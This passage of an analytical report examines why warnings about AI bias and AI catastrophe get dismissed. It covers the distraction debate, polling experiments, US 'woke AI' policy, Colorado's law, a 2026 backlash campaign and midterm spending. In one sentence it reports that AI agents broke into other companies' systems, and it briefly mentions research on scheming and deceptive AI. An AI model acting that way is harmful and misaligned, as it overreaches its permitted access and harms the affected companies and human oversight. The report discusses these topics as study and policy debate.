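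The formula is also no excuse for an unfair tool when the base rates are the same. In the invented hiring example at the start of the report, half the women and half the men were qualified, so the mathematics did not require the model to reject twice as many qualified women as qualified men.

How much a false positive matters depends on what happens to the person who gets the label. If a high-risk label adds six months in jail, people in group A who would not reoffend will spend an average of 0.9 months longer in jail (six months multiplied by the 15-point gap) than those in group B. If the label instead gives people a place in a support programme, group A will get more help.

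A difference between groups in one statistic is not enough to show whether a tool is unfair, but a critic can still object to inaccurate predictions, unreliable records, or a choice of measure that puts the burden on people who have done nothing wrong.

### Lost credibility

Alberto Romero thinks many people stopped listening to AI ethicists because the ethicists were wrong about AI's abilities. In *Why No One Wants AI Ethics Anymore*, written after the release of ChatGPT, he praises the field's goals and agrees with many of its warnings, but complains that its leading figures kept ridiculing language models while the models got better. The most famous insult, "stochastic parrot", came from the paper that Google had asked Timnit Gebru to withdraw. Romero argues that once people saw for themselves that ChatGPT was useful, they stopped taking the same critics seriously about discrimination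 and regulation.

Some people in the field shared this worry, including Kristian Lum, a researcher at the University of Chicago. She warned colleagues that continuing to push a "snake oil narrative" about language models would threaten the field's credibility. She accepted that the models made stupid mistakes, but thought it absurd to deny that they were powerful.

Events have supported Romero and Lum on this point. By late 2026, general-purpose AI models could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and had proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. Anyone who still says language models are useless is wrong, and people are right to give less weight to that person's next prediction about AI's abilities.

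Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of the "stochastic parrot" paper, has not softened her position. In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and reject any position that acknowledges the harms but allows for responsible use. They argue that people who cite AI's scientific successes often mix up different technologies and rely on exaggerated news reports. This is sometimes true. For example, a program that reads printed text can be very useful, but its usefulness is not evidence about chatbots. The objection does not apply, however, to a mathematical proof that a language model found and a computer checked, because anyone can verify the proof without trusting a news report.

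Other parts of their case don't depend on AI being incapable. They object to the conduct of the companies that sell these systems, and a company can behave badly while selling a product that works. They also ask how people who say they use chatbots carefully can know they are safe. This is a good question, because the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were often confident when they had missed hidden defects.

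Bender and Muldowney also have an answer to critics like Romero. They suspect that people who say strong criticism will put others off are really describing their own discomfort. They offer no evidence for this, but Romero offers little for his claim that the public has stopped listening. The polls described earlier show that Americans became much more concerned about AI in the months after ChatGPT's release. Its usefulness evidently did not reassure them, though the polls don't show whether they trusted ethicists.

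A mistake about AI's abilities should reduce trust in claims that depend on the same judgement. It has little bearing on a count of how many qualified women a hiring model rejects, because someone else can repeat the count. Lum also points out that powerful models make research on harms more urgent. A convincing imitation of someone's voice, for instance, is more useful to a fraudster than a bad one. The credibility argument therefore defeats only the warnings that rely on AI not working.

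### Vagueness and moralising

The charge of vagueness also comes from inside the field. *Ideal theory in AI ethics* (Estrada, 2020) asks why AI ethics research has been so successful in universities but had so little effect on industry. Part of Estrada's answer is that researchers from different disciplines easily agree that fairness is good but find it much harder to agree on what it requires in a real case, so they spend their time comparing abstract models of it. Technology companies also fund much of the field, which gives researchers a reason to avoid uncomfortable subjects. Estrada wants them to study the people whom AI systems affect and the conditions in which companies use those systems.

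A sceptic can reasonably set aside a demand to make a system "responsible" if nobody can explain what would satisfy it, because there is no evidence to weigh until someone does. But this is no reason to ignore the field's precise claims. The four-fifths rule, for example, sets a threshold and requires a test of statistical significance, so a company can find out whether it has failed.

Even the word "bias" can cause confusion. Bridewell and colleagues distinguish three meanings. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions a program needs in order to learn, such as that two quantities are related by a straight line. Sampling bias comes from unrepresentative data, and systemic bias comes from inequalities in society. An engineer thinking of inductive bias may consider a demand to remove all bias ignorant, because a program without assumptions couldn't learn anything. An advocate can avoid this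 misunderstanding by saying which group the system treats worse, and by how much.

People who complain about moralising often object to how advocates treat those who disagree. Domingos says that after he questioned the new ethics rules at NeurIPS, people insulted and threatened him on Twitter. He also says a research director published a list of people to "cancel" because they had followed him or liked his posts. GeekWire reports that his former department denounced his comments. Domingos was harsh too, calling his opponents "militant liberals" and a "cancel mob".

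When people punish dissent, apparent agreement among experts becomes less convincing, even though bad manners don't make a measurement wrong. A junior researcher who is afraid to like a post may also be afraid to criticise a weak paper. Outsiders then have good reason to distrust the claim that everyone in the field agrees, and to ask for the data.

Sceptics have less reason to treat algorithmic bias as a concern for only one political side. Peters (2022) argues in *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that algorithms can be biased against people for their political views as well as their social identity. Domingos himself warns that algorithms could impose a "militantly liberal" society "by the back door". If so, people's values can affect what algorithms do, and conservatives also have a reason to check them for bias.

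Scepticism is justified when a claim about AI ethics is too vague to test, but the claims that can be tested still deserve concern. Moralising by advocates doesn't weaken those claims, but it does affect how advocates should respond to scepticism. If they want sceptics to examine the evidence, they have to make it safe to disagree about it.

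## Do warnings about current harms and about future catastrophe undermine each other?

People who worry about AI also dismiss one another's warnings. Many in AI ethics say that AI safety researchers' and advocates' talk of catastrophe draws attention away from current harms, and some in AI safety make the reverse complaint.

### The 2023 letters and the replies

The accusation that warnings about future catastrophe draw attention away from current harms predates ChatGPT. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made a version of it in *Nature* in 2016, and an interview study, *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, reports the worry that stories about superintelligence, though important, may distract people from pressing current issues. The disagreement became a public quarrel in 2023.

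On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks to humanity, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on the "stochastic parrot" paper replied that the letter focused on hypothetical systems and ignored the harm companies were already doing with real ones. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

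In June the editors of *Nature* urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates such risks, quotes their conclusion that serious discussion of "actual risks" is what helps. That wording implies that extinction isn't an actual risk, which is the point in dispute. The editors also thought that talk of extinction suited technology companies. But Nick Clegg, then a Meta executive, made the same argument as the editors in November, saying that "futuristic predictions" should not crowd out more immediate challenges.

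People on the safety side were dismissive too. When Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter" (quoted in Silva). Hinton, asked about the risks Gebru had described, said that bias and discrimination were less serious threats than machines replacing people as the "apex intelligence". Someone who expects extinction could rank it first for Tegmark's reason, but that doesn't justify neglecting surveillance, because people will have to live with it if they survive.

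Open attacks of this kind are rare in academic papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety and used a language model to score how each one treated the other field. The model classified only 32 papers, fewer than 1%, as attempts to discredit the other field. The share was higher among ethics papers (1.48%) than safety papers (0.34%). The model put 95.4% of papers in a category called disengagement. A paper could be put there simply for never discussing the other field, as a specialist paper on software attacks might be, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the category as a refusal to engage. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their scores agreed only moderately with the model's until they read its explanations and changed some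 of their own.

### What the distraction claim says

The distraction claim is that talk of an AI catastrophe causes some people to give less attention, money or time to AI's current harms than they otherwise would. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, add that this mostly hurts marginalised communities, who must wait for justice until somebody has dealt with a speculative risk.

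The word "otherwise" matters. Suppose a foundation spent $10 million on current harms in 2022 and $12 million in 2024. If it would have spent $15 million had nobody mentioned extinction, the talk was a distraction even though the budget grew. If it would have spent $11 million, the talk helped. Each version of the claim needs its own evidence:

| What people would give less of | What could test it |
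|---|---|
| Public concern | Experiments that show people different warnings and measure their worries |
| Funding | Grant records, compared with a good estimate of what funders would have spent anyway |
| Policy | Records of how lawmakers chose topics for hearings and bills, and what they dropped |
| Researchers' time | Careers and publications, to see whether people left one subject for the other |

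People who think these warnings undermine each other have mostly argued about who controls the conversation. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist at the university, and her colleagues argue that news outlets want dramatic stories, and that technology leaders have a financial stake in AI and know that fear of a distant catastrophe can draw attention away from AI's present harms. Jecker adds that most people in the industry don't have to worry that a biased algorithm will deny them a job, a loan or parole. She and her colleagues still propose taking catastrophe seriously, alongside other urgent concerns.

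Gebru and Émile Torres go further, tracing much of the AI safety movement's thinking to eugenics and arguing that its focus on future threats hides harm from today's systems. Silva, who builds on their work, says that people who consider only threats to all of humanity will never see a harm to Black people as catastrophic, however severe. This may explain whose suffering a movement overlooks, but the history of an idea cannot show how dangerous advanced AI is.

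Opponents reply that more attention to one concern may bring more attention to the other. People have limited attention, but what they neglect may be unrelated to AI. A newspaper that runs an extra story about AI might drop one about house prices, and a reader alarmed by the AI story may be more willing to read about biased hiring. Some remedies, such as better ways to inspect what a model is doing, also serve both causes. The reply is weaker when the time available for AI is fixed, as it is for a technology reporter with limited hours each week or a committee that holds one hearing on AI and must choose its witnesses.

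The two sides also disagree about how likely extinction is. Someone who thinks it wildly unlikely will consider any time spent on it wasted, even if none of that time would have gone to bias, but someone who puts the chance at one in ten will think the time well spent even if it takes some away from bias. Evidence of displacement can't settle that disagreement, so they would do better to argue about the probability.

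### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people, recruited through Prolific and balanced for gender and ideology. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June.

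One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi kept the style constant by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. In Study 1 they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely they thought it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up probability and severity. In Study 2 they therefore asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three measures. These are the effects of reading the existential-risk headlines:

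| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
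| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a 5% threshold would produce about three false positives even if none of the effects were real.

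The headlines made people take existential risk somewhat more seriously. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. Six of the table's seven estimates for those harms are positive and one is negative.

The negative estimate, a drop of 0.42 points, is what we would expect if the distraction claim were true, but Study 3 was larger and found no such drop. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4 points, which is consistent with at most a small decline among Americans. The results might differ because half of Study 2's participants were British, and because each person in Study 2 rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them. The paper's conclusion that there is no consistent evidence of distraction is better supported than the claim in its title.

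In Study 3, participants also rated immediate harms above existential ones on both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two about equally on impact.

The experiments have limits even as a test of opinion. Participants read five headlines once, but the concern is about the effect of years of coverage. The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the existential-risk group cannot show whether a difference came from the existential-risk headlines or from reading any news about AI. The main measures were ratings, so participants could rate one concern higher without rating another lower.

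Budgets and legislative calendars work differently. Hoes and Gilardi's participants didn't have to divide money or drop a bill. Hoes and Gilardi also chose the headlines, so they couldn't test the part of the distraction claim that concerns which headlines editors choose. Foundations and legislators may also respond more to lobbyists and colleagues than to average opinion. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), still treats funding, agenda-setting and regulatory attention as open questions.

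Behaviour outside the laboratory weakly supports the same result. Google searches for most prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations stayed about level or rose after the spring of 2023. Bender and Meredith Whittaker, another critic of the extinction warnings, gained Twitter followers faster around that time. The quarrel may have given them a larger audience.

### Laws, grants and papers

In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned that putting hypothetical harms first shifts "the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". At the end of that month President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, has since said he was wrong about this distraction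 argument. He thinks the ethics and safety camps, though reluctant to work together, have often benefited from each other's lobbying, beginning with that order.

The British government's AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were the best place to address bias and misinformation. The merit of handing those problems over depends on what those processes went on to do.

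Silva also notes that most leading AI companies' frameworks for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but set no threshold for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. The other companies might have left discrimination out even without warnings about future catastrophe.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The article argues that neither apocalyptic talk nor the usual focus on immediate harms captures what AI may do to poorer countries.

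*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews each premise of the claim that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms. It finds the claim largely unsupported, because attention to those harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown. That is a fair reading of the evidence so far, but it doesn't refute the claim, since attention might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

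The figures on funding have the same weakness. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. These grants make a sudden collapse in funding implausible, but they cover few recipients, and foundations can take months to change direction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, although they suspect it may be one of the main causes of confrontation between the fields.

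The evidence about researchers' time is better. At the ten conferences Silva studied, safety papers multiplied, but ethics papers also rose, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. Safety therefore gained its larger share mostly from other subjects. At the machine-learning and language conferences alone, however, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%, so safety may have displaced some ethics work there. Paper counts cannot show whether individual researchers switched.

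Most of the new safety papers didn't deal directly with catastrophe either. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about controlling uncooperative AI, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Nearly three quarters were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Safety researchers publish a lot outside conferences, so these figures probably understate their work on catastrophe.

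### The opposite complaint

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for shutting down advanced AI development, complained years before the 2023 letters that "ethical" discussion would be a "cheap, easy, attention-grabbing distraction" from technical problems. He meant the ethics of future general AI, which he compared to bridge-building, where the ethical task is to keep the bridge up and the hard part is knowing how. He has also complained that "modern small issues" derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone.

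In an ordinary conversation, one person might raise the possibility of extinction, and another might dismiss it but offer to support an audit for bias. The second person may think this is a generous compromise, but the audit would do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Some safety advocates also argue that halting the development of more powerful AI would limit some nearer harms, whereas a company that fixes a model's bias can still build more dangerous models.

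The argument works only for harms that come from new and more powerful systems. A halt would not have fixed the hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs, because it was already in use and was far simpler than a chatbot. There is also little evidence for the complaint that warnings about current harms draw attention away from catastrophe. Safety research grew quickly while ethics research continued, and company frameworks concentrate on catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment could test whether headlines about immediate harms reduce concern about extinction, since one group read only those headlines, but the regressions in their article cover only the existential-risk headlines.

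### Attempts to join the fields

One proposal is to stop defining AI safety by the risk of human extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, warn that this definition may put off researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field's work, and make people who doubt predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, a practical problem for systems already in use.

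The review shows that an engineer can work on safety without believing in an AI apocalypse, but it doesn't test whether talk of extinction drives people away. It is broad partly because its search terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", whereas Silva counted general robustness work separately. The search ended in November 2023, before most of the growth in safety papers at conferences.

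Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences to measure how often the two fields work together, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the figure rose to 90.7%, so the links between the fields depended on few people. Yet about half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so many researchers evidently share some subjects with the other field without collaborating with people in it.

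Differences in method may help keep AI safety and AI ethics apart. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in the two fields and interviewed 17. They recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings the fields together. Participants rated how useful different methods would be for studying four risks, from the erosion of people's skills to human extinction. The methods included research with people, such as testing a remedy on users, and research without them, such as building an automated benchmark.

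Researchers who study AI in its social setting rated methods that study people 0.74 points higher than other methods. Technical researchers also favored these methods for serious current risks, but by 0.32 points less. They collaborated across disciplines less than the other groups did. Some of their reluctance is reasonable. Interviewees described badly controlled experiments, and models that change too often to test with new participants each time. Studies with people can also be expensive. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had lost the grant for a $300,000 study with people.

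Bo and colleagues acknowledge that participants at a conference meant to unite the fields are probably friendlier to the idea than most researchers, so the real divide may be wider. Even at that conference, one interviewee said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another thought that the attempts to bridge the fields hadn't quite worked that year.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest starting with shared problems instead of merging the communities. Researchers in both fields doubt that benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, and could work out together what they can conclude from a test result. They could also study how safeguards interfere with each other. Silva found papers showing that filters for toxic language, and some of the training meant to make models behave well, harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers present their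 findings as ethics, so a safety team that reads only safety papers could install such a filter without knowing that it harms these users.

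## How do industry and party politics encourage dismissal?

Most people hear warnings about AI through politics and the news, not research papers. Suppose two voters read that a hiring model rejects twice as many qualified women as qualified men. One has heard such findings only from politicians she votes for, and the other only from politicians he votes against. She believes the result and he rejects it, though neither has looked at the test. Their views on the issue have become part of their political identity, so changing their minds would feel like changing sides.

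Judging a claim by who makes it is sometimes reasonable. Few people can test a hiring model themselves, so it makes sense to ask what the messenger stands to gain. It becomes dismissal when people consider nothing else. Politicians in the United States encouraged this in 2025 by making concern about algorithmic bias a sign of political allegiance, and in September 2026 some of them tried to do the same with warnings about AI catastrophe.

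### "Woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies that developers build into AI. Its definition of DEI includes not only the distortion of facts about race or sex but also the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) quotes Trump as saying that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models."

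The order responds partly to a real fault. It mentions a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, an overcorrection like the one described earlier in Google's Gemini. It also condemns discrimination by race or sex and doesn't forbid testing for bias. But it treats "unconscious bias" as part of a destructive ideology, which gives readers a reason to reject warnings about such bias without reading them and gives companies hoping for federal contracts a reason to avoid the phrase.

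The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, recommended removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The plan treated misinformation as a political subject, but many specialists consider it a basic risk. It was one of the three most common worries in University College London's survey of AI researchers.

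Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had changed its instructions to scientists who work with its AI Safety Institute. In a new agreement, NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". That June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Scientists could still measure unequal error rates without calling it "fairness", so a fall in the use of the word after 2025 would be weak evidence that researchers had lost interest.

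Measuring political bias in a model is legitimate, but an administration that wanted less bias of every kind could have added political bias to the list and kept fairness.

### Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination

Colorado passed a law in 2024 to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Some of the resistance came from Democrats, whose party had passed it. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it with reservations about the burden on businesses, and legislators later postponed it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, arguing that Colorado's might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes between groups. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos had made much the same argument about debiasing.

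Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act in April 2026, and enforcement stopped (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). On 14 May the state repealed and replaced the law (LawFuel, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) says it focuses less on the technology and more on what happens to people when companies use it.

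In July 2026 the Trump administration issued a proposal aimed at state AI laws that it considered ideological. The proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Officials may have drafted the passage before the repeal in May, but the law was evidently still useful as a symbol after it no longer threatened businesses.

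The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, raised objections of a different kind that October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, welcomes several of Colorado's revisions but argues that some of the draft rules go beyond the law or would be unworkable. Crenshaw asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, and for a published estimate of the costs. The Chamber also considers the state attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" too vague to plan around. The Chamber's members would save money if Colorado agreed to its requests, but the objections are reasoned, because the state could answer them with a timetable and a cost study.

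### The campaign of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced in a Twitter thread that he was resigning from Anthropic, and warned about the dangers of AI. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the thread had 173 million views by late September. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 drew less public reaction, and Fortune (2026) suggests that this was because there was no backlash against AI at the time. There was one when Coxon resigned. AI agents had recently broken into other companies' systems, and the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for slower development.

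Trump answered on 14 September with a series of posts calling the fears a hoax and accusing Democrats of spreading them. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu (2026) points out in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put the warnings in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. People who already regard those as hoaxes can dismiss the warnings about AI without learning anything about it.

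Much of the campaign was about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how money and time can do the most good. Some of its supporters fund AI safety research. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Gold (2026) describes official memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*.

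A memo by one of Trump's outside political advisers also circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and describe it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser accuses the movement of putting "shrimp over families", because some members worry about the welfare of shrimp, and says Amodei helped build its network. Amodei has said he isn't a member. The memo also brings up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without tying them directly to him. None of this bears on whether companies can control their AI agents, but a reader who dislikes veganism could finish the memo feeling that it had settled that question.

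Johnston tried to find out who was promoting the attacks by using keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts. Johnston sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Another was that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary, which is a serious argument regardless of who makes it. All nine became much more common just after Coxon resigned.

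Some of the accounts that spread the campaign have documented links to industry. One belongs to Leading the Future, a political network whose largest donors are investors in AI and an OpenAI executive. Another belongs to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are among those donors. A third belongs to Innovation Council Action. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that its directors include executives at the venture capital firm of David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks also co-hosts the All-In podcast, which helped spread the campaign and had co-hosted the event where Trump announced the "woke AI" order.

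Johnston infers that the campaign was centrally directed, largely from the timing of the posts and the connections between the accounts. But people who independently disliked a viral thread would also have posted at the same time. Johnston also suspects that someone planted certain tabloid articles, but doesn't show who did. The study began with accounts that were making the attacks, so it can't measure what share of all sceptics have ties to industry. Some of the heaviest posters, including a few on the left who consider the fears industry hype, had no such ties that Johnston knew of.

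Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Sacks and his co-hosts also called the alarm a "psyop" timed for the election. This theory has the same weakness, because a surge of posts after a dramatic event is poor evidence of a plot on either side.

### Who pays for the warnings, and who gains?

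The accusers are right that AI safety has rich backers. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* reports that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the main funder of effective altruism, made AI safety a priority in 2016. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its founder, Dustin Moskovitz, and another major AI safety donor, Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). So some of the people who fund warnings about AI also own, or have owned, part of an AI company.

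Critics apply this argument to conservative groups too. Humans First got the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to sign its founding document, but The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls the group a front for the effective altruist left. If the organisers hid their connections, supporters have a fair complaint. But most Republicans in several polls already thought AI was moving too fast, so the group didn't need to create that opinion.

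Sacks has argued that "propaganda money" changed American opinion, citing a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms (Fortune, 2025). The poll can't establish what caused the gap, because the two countries differ in many ways, including what their newspapers may print. In the same article, Adelstein, a defender of effective altruism, replied that a risk doesn't become unreal because some wealthy people take it seriously. That is correct, though their money can still affect which risks the public hears about.

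A more specific charge is that safety rules would protect large companies from competition. Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Anthropic also presents itself as more careful than its rivals, so it may gain customers when people worry about careless AI companies. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump say the regulation Anthropic prefers would favour Anthropic. The company replies that every AI company, including itself, needs more scrutiny.

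Some evidence counts against this theory. Large companies don't agree that regulation would help them, since their executives and investors are paying to stop it. Legislators can exempt small firms, as California did when it applied the strictest parts of its frontier AI law only to the largest developers. Amodei's warnings contributed to a quarrel with the administration at a risky time, when Anthropic was preparing to offer shares to the public. The theory also explains little about people who give up jobs at these companies to issue a warning.

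Trump asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own businesses. He suspected a conspiracy, but some executives may believe what they say, and others may believe it and also expect to profit. The charge of self-interest is therefore most useful against a particular proposal, where someone can work out which companies would pay, and least useful as a reason to ignore a test result.

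### Campaign money and the midterms

AI companies and their critics both spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, which may raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, describes three main groups:

| Group | Main backers | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light regulation under one federal law | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
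| Public First | Anthropic | Binding safety rules | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Making the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | All their targets lost |

Gage puts total spending at $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from groups that wanted stronger rules and $27.9 million from their opponents. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the total at $79 million. The side warning about AI therefore declared more spending on candidates than its opponents did, and much of its money came from an AI company. These figures cover only declared spending, however. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million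 through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so voters hardly rejected the cause. But any legislator considering a similar law could see what had happened to Bores, so this kind of spending can keep politicians quiet even if it doesn't change any votes.

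Winning records can add to the fear. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network, advertised a success rate of about 92%, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The Intercept found that AI groups were cautious too, and had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October.

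Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general-election race. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night and would have won many of these races anyway, although the industry's critics claimed a great victory. Gage counts eleven defeated targets, but the list has only ten people because it includes the Ohio senator Jon Husted twice, once for each group that opposed him. Nine of the ten were Republicans. Public First offers a better test because it backed candidates of both parties for the same reason. Their results mostly followed their party, which suggests that AI money mattered much less than the national swing.

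How much voters cared about AI is also unclear. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that AI decided few votes outside local contests. Both could be right, since people can care a great deal about AI and still vote for their usual party. Local ballot measures had no party labels, and voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41, but those votes were about buildings rather than biased or unsafe models.

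Even so, the results may change what politicians are willing to say. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less. Sean Spicer, Trump's former press secretary, wrote in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (2026) that the Republican Party had lost ground on AI safety and should put Trump's AI accord into law.

### How much does party explain?

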